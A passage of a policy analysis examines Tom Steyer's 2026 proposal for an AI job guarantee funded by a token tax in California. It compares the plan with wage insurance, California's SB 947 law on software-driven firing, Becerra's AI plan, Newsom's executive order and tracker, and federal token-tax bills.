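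Suppose the adjuster finds a job at $64,000 after six months. Half of the $21,000 drop in his pay is $10,500, so under those 2001 terms he would get the maximum of $10,000 a year. His income would be $74,000 a year for the next 18 months, and the insurance would cost $15,000 in total. A guaranteed job would cost the state about $80,000 a year and pay him $52,000.

If 28,000 displaced Californians a year all found work after six months and drew the maximum benefit, the yearly cost would be $420 million, the same as the estimated revenue from a 3% token tax. The actual cost would be lower, because some people would find jobs that paid as well as their old ones and others would not find work. Providing 28,000 guaranteed jobs would cost $2.2 billion a year.

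The evidence is encouraging but thin. The earnings gain that Benjamin Hyman and his colleagues found among American workers over 50 came mostly from people returning to work sooner. A randomized trial in Canada in the mid-1990s offered displaced workers 75% of the drop in their earnings if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. Its results were less impressive. The offer temporarily raised full-time employment by about four percentage points and barely changed how much people collected in unemployment benefits. The Canadian design is stronger because it assigned the offer randomly, while the American study is more recent and followed people for longer. Neither study covered professionals in their thirties whose whole occupation was shrinking.

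Wage insurance would be a better first offer than a public job for someone like the adjuster, who can find other work but at a lower salary. It gives nothing to the graduate, who has no former salary, or to a bookkeeper whom nobody will hire. If AI left many people unable to find work, California would need the public jobs as well. Some employers might also offer lower pay, knowing the state would cover part of the difference.

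### The agency's three tasks

Steyer's AI Worker Protection Administration (AIWPA) would have managed job investments, ensured "worker protections and human oversight," and brought outside groups together to adopt rules. Public bodies in California already do part of each of these tasks.

Several state agencies already spend money on jobs. The California Workforce Development Board funds training and apprenticeships, often in partnership with unions and employers. The Employment Training Panel reimburses companies for training their workers, using a separate 0.1% payroll tax that costs employers up to $7 per worker. EDD helps run local job centers. None of them has to find a job for everyone who asks, so that duty would have been new, as would the power to make a county or nonprofit create one.

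Several California agencies already share enforcement. The Labor Commissioner handles unpaid wages and retaliation against workers. The Civil Rights Department handles discrimination, including discrimination by software. The Civil Rights Council's rules on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). The California Privacy Protection Agency finished its rules on automated decisions in 2025 as well. The Department of Technology keeps an inventory of high-risk automated systems that state agencies use.

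The closest equivalent to Steyer's rule-making group is the Fast Food Council, which the legislature created in 2023 to bring restaurant owners and workers together and gave the power to raise the industry's minimum wage within limits. The AIWPA would have needed a similar grant of power, because a panel that a governor convenes without legislation can give advice but can't bind employers.

As governor, Steyer could have set up an advisory panel by executive order. He could also have proposed a plan to combine existing offices, which would have taken effect unless either house of the legislature voted it down within 60 days. Newsom used this procedure in 2025 to create a housing agency. But a reorganization can't give officials powers that the law doesn't already provide. The legislature would have had to pass a law to define the AIWPA's authority over employers, set penalties, let the agency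 write binding rules and give it a budget.

The AIWPA would also have needed time to write its rules. Voters created the Privacy Protection Agency in November 2020, and it did not finish its rules on automated decisions until September 2025. If the AIWPA had taken as long after a law passed in 2027, it would have finished its first major rules in 2032, after Steyer's first term.

### The No Robo Bosses bills

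The California legislature tried to regulate employers' use of automated tools without waiting for a new agency. In 2025, State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed Senate Bill 7, the No Robo Bosses Act. His original version would have required human oversight when employers used such tools for hiring, promotion, discipline or firing, according to Politico's *Former Congress member McNerney proposes new rules for ‘robot bosses’ in California*. The version that passed, which the governor vetoed, would have required employers to tell employees and job applicants that they were using the tools, according to Mondaq's *California governor vetoes bill that would have required employers to provide notice*. It also would have banned firing or disciplining people based on software alone.

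Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools," according to HR Dive. His objection to the notices was reasonable, since an employer might have had to warn staff about ordinary scheduling software. But the veto did little to address the narrower concern that a person could lose a job because of a score nobody had checked.

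Sen. Jerry McNerney introduced another bill, Senate Bill 947, in 2026, which does not cover hiring. The Senate passed the final version 28 to 10 and the Assembly passed it 53 to 14, according to his office. Newsom signed it on September 30, and its requirements take effect on July 1, 2027.

Suppose a warehouse's software ranks a worker in the bottom 5% for speed and recommends firing her. Under SB 947, her employer can't fire her based on that ranking alone. If the ranking is the main reason, a human reviewer has to corroborate it, using the data behind it or other evidence such as her personnel file and interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer finds that the scanner at her station was broken for a week, for example, the employer can't rely on the ranking. If the employer fires her, it has to tell her that it relied mainly on software and that a person reviewed the decision. She can then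 ask for a description of her data.

The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers weakened the bill. An early version let workers sue for damages, but only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the final law. Workers could have obtained copies of the last 12 months of their data, but now they can get only a description. Lawmakers also replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed "deactivation," app companies' term for cutting off a driver, so the law probably doesn't protect most gig workers.

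The penalty is $500 per violation. Duane Morris' *Robo Boss Rejection* (2025) reports the same penalty in SB 7. If an employer illegally fired 100 people and the state counted each as one violation, the fine would be $50,000. Reviewing each case for an hour might have cost $6,000 in total. Complying is cheaper if the employer thinks it has more than a 12% chance of getting caught, and an employer that is caught might also have to give people their jobs back. Whether the odds are that high depends on the Labor Commissioner, whose office had a backlog of 47,000 wage claims and typically took more than two years to decide one, according to a 2024 report by the California State Auditor.

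SB 947 would not have saved the call-center worker's job, because it doesn't restrict an employer's decision to replace workers with AI. The law might apply if her employer used software to choose which 40 of 60 people to lay off.

Some lesser-known laws from the same month come closer to that. According to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), Newsom signed bills that bar the California State University from replacing faculty with AI, require public school employees to be people, and make businesses provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request. The last law could keep some call-center workers employed at no direct cost to the state, though customers may pay higher prices. He also signed limits on AI surveillance at work and Senate Bill 951, which orders EDD to study AI's effects on hiring. *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded*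 (Johnson, 2026) reports that he approved only some of the eight AI bills that unions had made a condition of supporting him for president.

### One agency or several

The best reason for a single agency is that the present system is hard on workers. The warehouse worker would go to EDD for benefits, the Labor Commissioner if nobody had reviewed her ranking, the Civil Rights Department if the software was biased against older workers, and a job center for training. One office could take all four requests. Its investigators would also learn which employers were automating, and its job managers could use that information to prepare places before the layoffs. Few state offices can afford several experts on these systems, so it makes sense to bring them into one agency.

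Combining spending with regulation is riskier. Suppose the AIWPA gave a county $40 million to employ 500 people, and the county then used software to fire some of them without a proper review. Agency officials could fine the county, but they would be admitting that their own program had gone wrong, and they might lose an employer they needed. Unions could also have a conflict of interest, because they would help write the rules while applying for training grants.

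The federal government has broken up regulatory agencies over conflicts of interest before. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, in 1974 after years of complaints that it neglected safety. The Interior Department broke up the federal office that both policed offshore drilling and collected the government's oil royalties after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. An AIWPA funded by the token tax would have had a similar conflict, because its revenue would have risen whenever companies used more AI.

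In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes that unions instead of the government run unemployment benefits and retraining, partly to help unions recruit members. That would give workers an advocate that doesn't depend on the governor, but most Californians don't belong to a union, and many would want a way to claim benefits without dealing with one.

California could get most of the advantages of the AIWPA without creating it. The Labor and Workforce Development Agency already includes EDD, the workforce board, the training panel and the Labor Commissioner, in separate departments under one secretary. The legislature could add a common application form, a shared team of AI specialists and enough investigators to clear the backlog. An office that finds jobs for people would fit there too, as long as another office inspected the employers it paid.

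## How the plan was received, and what became of it

Tom Steyer announced the job guarantee 25 days before the June primary, which left little time to study it. Common Dreams quoted an early supporter, Charles Idelson, a former communications director of National Nurses United, who praised Steyer for "addressing a growing danger for California's working class." The first news article on the plan was WIRED's *There’s a Long-Shot Proposal to Protect California Workers From AI*, and "long shot" proved to be a fair description of the plan's chances.

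### Who supported Steyer, and whether AI was the reason

Unions of teachers, nurses, hotel workers and film crews endorsed Steyer, as did the Sierra Club and the former labor secretary Robert Reich. Nichols thought the clarity of Steyer's message on AI helped win him the backing of the unions and of Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley.

The endorsers emphasized issues other than the job guarantee. In the Steyer campaign's *Representative Ro Khanna Endorses Tom Steyer for Governor*, Khanna praised Steyer for wanting to tax billionaires, get corporate money out of Sacramento and pass single-payer health care. AFSCME Local 3299, a union of University of California workers, cited affordability and his independence from big donors in a statement released by his campaign. The California Nurses Association called his "strong positions" non-negotiable. It has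 campaigned for single-payer health care for years, so it probably cared most about that position.

The endorsement from the California Federation of Labor Unions, which represents 1,300 unions and 2.3 million workers, is more plausibly linked to Steyer's AI policies, since the federation's leaders were pressing Governor Gavin Newsom to act on AI at the time. But Steyer thanked the federation for including him "among the candidates" it endorsed, according to his campaign's *California Federation of Labor Supports Tom Steyer for Governor*, so it had backed at least one other candidate. A shared endorsement is weak evidence that the federation preferred his AI policies.

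The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that had sponsored Senate Bill 53, California's law on catastrophic risks from AI, clearly did endorse Steyer because of AI. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, listed mandatory safety tests, minimum safety standards and the sovereign wealth fund as reasons. Steyer's campaign announced the endorsement before it published the May plan, so the group was endorsing the fund as a way to share AI's gains and had not yet seen a job guarantee.

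### Who opposed him

By late April, before Steyer had promised a job guarantee, business groups were already attacking him more than any other candidate (Fortune, 2026). KQED's *Tom Steyer Vows to Challenge Corporate Power and Protect Workers from AI* (2026) lists big oil companies, technology companies and the utility PG&E among those that funded opposition to him. The oil companies and PG&E had little reason to care about a token tax, and Steyer had fought the oil industry for more than a decade.

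Meta gave $950,000 to a political committee supporting Xavier Becerra, one of Steyer's Democratic rivals, according to Nichols. Steyer responded that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, "wants a friend in Sacramento. I won't be." Meta would probably have had to pay the token tax, but Steyer also wanted to ban children under 16 from social media, which would have reduced the company's user base even without the tax. The donation doesn't show which proposal worried Meta more.

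None of these opponents seems to have published a detailed case against the guarantee. The most developed criticism came from economists and other writers who objected to token taxes in general, and it would have applied however Steyer planned to spend the revenue.

### What Becerra and Hilton offered

Xavier Becerra, a former state attorney general and federal health secretary, had published his own AI plan days before Steyer announced the guarantee. As it stood in July, his campaign's plan, titled *Artificial Intelligence*, had 11 points. On jobs, he promised "stackable" training, meaning short courses that add up to a larger qualification, and "real, reachable transition support" for workers whose jobs change. He did not give an amount, a start date or a source of money.

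| | Steyer's May plan | Becerra's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who loses a job to AI | A good-paying job with benefits | Training and transition support |
| New money | A token tax | No source named |
| Unemployment insurance | Expand it | Not mentioned |
| Who would run it | A new state agency | Existing agencies, colleges and industry partners |
| Software that makes decisions about workers | "Human oversight" | Transparency and human review |
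| Public computing for AI | Not mentioned | Fund CalCompute, a planned state computing center |

A call-center worker who lost her job to AI could take a course under Becerra's plan and then compete for work. Steyer promised her a guaranteed job. But neither candidate had a budget for his plan, so she couldn't have counted on either promise.

The two plans also conflict over office work in government. Becerra wants state agencies to use AI to issue permits faster and help people find benefits, but these tasks are among the public work that would best suit displaced office workers. He would give civil servants a say before an agency automates their work, which protects current employees more than it helps people outside government who need a job.

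Steve Hilton, the Republican who reached the November election, is a political commentator and former adviser to British Prime Minister David Cameron. His position on workers displaced by AI is less clear. One of his main promises was to exempt the first $100,000 of income from state income tax, so he was unlikely to support a new tax to pay for public jobs. In September, Newsom called for two new AI safety requirements, and neither Becerra nor Hilton would commit to them, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026).

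### Where the attacks on Becerra went too far

Tom Steyer's campaign used the last third of its May press release to attack Becerra, claiming among other things that he had "no plan to tax AI companies or broadly share AI-generated wealth." Becerra indeed had no plan for such a tax and no mechanism for sharing the wealth. But he does write that the gains must reach everyone and that the government must be ready to adjust "tax, spending, and regulatory priorities," which leaves room for a token tax without committing him to one.

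The campaign also claimed that Becerra considered worker displacement inevitable, but his plan doesn't support this. He writes that automation is already eliminating jobs and promises to do "whatever it takes to keep people employed." A critic could reasonably call that promise vague, but it doesn't amount to accepting job losses.

In a subtitle, Steyer's campaign accused his rivals of taking "marching orders from Big Tech." Meta's donation to an outside committee shows that the company preferred Becerra to Steyer, but it doesn't prove that Becerra agreed to anything in return.

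The complaint about Becerra's time as attorney general is partly right. California and Alabama were the only states that stayed out of a joint investigation of Google in September 2019, and Becerra did not join the federal antitrust case against the company until December 2020. But his office had been investigating Facebook's privacy practices since 2018, and in November 2019 he went to court to make the company hand over documents.

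In the press release's side-by-side comparison of Steyer with Becerra, the campaign wrote that token tax revenue would go to "education, job training, and apprenticeships." The guarantee appears in the release's title but not in this description of how the state would spend the money.

### Did the plan affect the vote?

Steyer finished third among the 61 candidates on the June 2 primary ballot, behind Becerra and Hilton. He spent more than $215 million, much of it his own money. That is about 9% of his net worth, which Fortune put at $2.4 billion, and more than 200 times what Meta donated to the committee backing Becerra.

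No published poll or exit survey appears to show whether the job guarantee won or lost Steyer any votes. Becerra beat him with a more modest AI plan, but they differed in many other ways. Steyer was a billionaire seeking votes from people who distrust billionaires, while Becerra had held statewide office. Another leading Democrat, Eric Swalwell, had also left the race too late to take his name off the ballot, and his supporters had to choose another candidate. The result is consistent with the guarantee having helped Steyer by a few points or not at all.

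A pollster could have separated these effects by describing Steyer to two random groups of voters, mentioning the guarantee to only one, and comparing his support in each. But even that would measure how voters react when told about the guarantee, and many had probably never heard of it.

The November election doesn't show whether voters wanted a job guarantee either, because neither finalist offered one. Becerra won with 65.7% of the vote, the highest share for a candidate for governor of California since Earl Warren's in 1946. CalMatters' *Xavier Becerra is California’s next governor* (2026) notes that he made few policy commitments during the campaign, so even a win that large shows little about what voters want him to do about AI and jobs.

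### Newsom's order on AI and work

On May 21, less than two weeks after Steyer's announcement, Newsom signed an executive order directing state agencies to prepare for job losses from AI. It was California's first official response to the problem. Unions had been pressing Newsom since long before the announcement, so the order may not have been a response to Steyer. They had threatened to withhold support from his expected presidential campaign unless he protected workers from AI. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom’s populist act*, also describes AI-driven inequality as an issue Newsom chose to define that campaign.

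Newsom's executive order directs agencies to study policies such as severance standards, support for displaced workers and worker ownership of companies, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2026). It doesn't create a benefit, a tax or a job. The labor agency also has to identify retraining programs and work with unions on how contracts could deal with AI, according to the Miami Herald's *Gavin Newsom orders California to plan for aid to workers* (2026). DLA Piper's *California Governor issued Executive Order on AI workforce disruption* (2026) lists changes to the state's layoff notices as another possibility. Newsom signed one such change, Senate Bill 951, in September.

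A severance standard could help displaced workers sooner than a public job could. Since April 2023, New Jersey has required large employers to pay workers who lose their jobs in a mass layoff a week's wages for each year of service. At that rate, a call-center worker who earned $808 a week and had been there for eight years would get $6,464, equal to 16 weeks of her unemployment benefit. The employer would pay, and nobody would have to prove that AI caused the layoff. But New Jersey's rule covers only employers with at least 100 workers, so a call center with 60 would owe her nothing. Workers who did get severance would still need a job when it ran out.

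Worker ownership would share the gains from AI without a tax. If employees own 10% of a company and AI raises its yearly profit by $5 million, their share of the increase is $500,000. But employees usually cash out their shares when they leave, so those replaced by AI would miss most of the later gains.

Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state labor federation, welcomed Newsom's order but said "it's not enough to just study the issue," according to Piedmont Exedra's *After AI layoffs, Newsom orders state government to find ways*. Her criticism is fair from the point of view of someone who loses a job this year. Steyer, however, promised a benefit before anyone had done the studies needed to design it.

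### The tracker

The state published the first product of the order, the California AI-Unemployment Tracker, on June 25. The tracker combines claims for unemployment benefits with measures of each occupation's exposure to AI, according to California Policy Lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026). The lab, a research group at the University of California, built it with the governor's office and EDD. The governor's office describes it as an early warning system in *California becomes the first state to launch a tool to monitor* (2026).

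Suppose claims from customer service workers rise from 1,000 a month to 1,500, while claims from plumbers stay at 500. AI can do much more of a customer service worker's job than a plumber's, so one would expect this pattern if AI were replacing people. The same pattern would appear if a large retailer went bankrupt and closed its call centers. Officials can use the tracker to decide where to look, but it can't establish that AI caused a particular layoff.

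It also misses most freelancers and most graduates who haven't found a job, because they can't claim benefits. If AI mainly reduces hiring, claims could stay flat while young people's prospects get much worse.

The tracker could still help the state decide which occupations to list under a job guarantee with presumptive eligibility. The state could add an occupation when AI exposure is high and claims have stayed well above normal for, say, six months.

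No agency appears to have published recommendations under the order by early December. EDD also has to report twice a year on how businesses use AI to make decisions about hiring and staff, but its deadline is the end of 2027. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so most of the results will go to Becerra, who can continue, change or cancel the work.

### Becerra and Steyer since the election

Becerra does not appear to have announced anything new on AI and jobs since he won. Miller and Kuang (2026), in *'Becerra era'*, report that he promised to work closely with the legislature but gave few details about policy. He will probably keep the tracker, since his own plan calls for continuously monitoring AI's effects on wages and employment and using the findings to decide where to spend training money. He also left open the possibility of "broader policy intervention" if the data justify it,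 but he has not specified what data would justify it or what he would do.

A token tax seems unlikely in his first year. He never proposed one, and the state's deficit will force him to choose between existing programs before he starts new ones. But the deficit could also make any new source of revenue attractive, in which case lawmakers might use the tax to protect schools and health care rather than to create jobs.

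There is no sign that Steyer has pursued the tax since June. He could propose an initiative without being governor, but he would need more signatures than before, because the requirement rises with turnout, which was higher in 2026 than in 2022.

| Type of initiative | Signatures needed before | Signatures needed after the 2026 election |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law (5% of votes) | 546,651 | About 666,000 |
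| Constitutional amendment (8% of votes) | 874,641 | About 1,066,000 |

Steyer could afford to pursue an amendment. At $20 a signature, putting it on the ballot would cost about $21 million, a tenth of what he spent on the primary. The campaign to pass it would cost far more, and the AI industry could easily afford to oppose it.

### Similar proposals elsewhere

Several other Democrats have proposed that AI companies help pay for the workers they displace. Steyer was not the first to do so, and there is no clear evidence that any of the others took the idea from him.

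Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed an AI Horizon Fund in September 2025, eight months before Steyer's guarantee. AI companies would pay into the fund, and the government would spend the money on worker retraining and infrastructure. Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would put the fund into law. Both plans would make companies that gain from AI pay for some of the disruption, but under Kelly's, workers would still have to find their own jobs.

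Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator who ran for the US Senate in 2026, proposed a token tax to pay for a workforce fund. Her plan resembles how Steyer described his own in the last weeks of his campaign, as a fee on AI and better training. In New Jersey, State Senator Troy Singleton has proposed a narrower bill on retraining.

| Proposal | Who would pay | What the money would fund | Is a job guaranteed? | Status in early December 2026 |
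|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyer, May 2026 | Large AI companies | A wealth fund, public projects and training | Promised, with no legal means to claim one | Never became a bill or ballot measure |
| Casar, August 2026 | Large AI companies | Grants for public jobs, with some training | No | Bill in Congress |
| Kelly, fund first proposed in September 2025 | AI companies | Retraining and infrastructure | No | Bill in Congress |
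| McMorrow, 2026 campaign | AI companies | A workforce fund | No | Campaign proposal |

Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act is the closest match to Steyer's plan. Unlike Steyer's plan, it has a tax rate that rises with job losses. The rate starts at 3% of revenue and stays there only while unemployment is at or below 5%.

If AI companies had $100 billion in taxable sales, a 3% tax would raise $3 billion, enough for 37,500 jobs nationwide at $80,000 each. If unemployment rose and the rate doubled to 6%, the tax would raise $6 billion, enough for 75,000 jobs, even if AI sales had not grown. Raising the rate with unemployment therefore addresses one of the main weaknesses of a fixed rate.

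Unemployment is a crude measure of the harm AI does. At November's unemployment rate of 4%, AI companies would pay the lowest rate despite the shortfall in white-collar jobs. If an oil shock caused a recession, they would pay a higher rate because of job losses they didn't cause. A rate tied to employment in the occupations most exposed to AI would track that harm more closely, but it would be much easier to dispute because someone would have to decide which occupations count.

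Casar described a somewhat different tax in an article for The American Prospect. He would also measure the computing power used to train and run AI models, to keep companies from gaming the token count. He would charge a higher rate when a big corporation uses AI than when an individual does. AI companies already sell separate business accounts, so they could apply two rates fairly easily. But an employee who used a personal account for work would pay the lower rate, and some employers would be tempted to encourage that.

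A federal tax would avoid several problems with a California tax. Companies couldn't escape it by buying AI through another state, the Internet Tax Freedom Act wouldn't apply, and Congress could borrow to keep paying for the jobs in a recession.

Congress is no closer than California to passing such a tax. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Casar and Kelly would have to introduce theirs again. Democrats will then control both houses, so the bills would have a better chance of a hearing. To become law, the bills would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.
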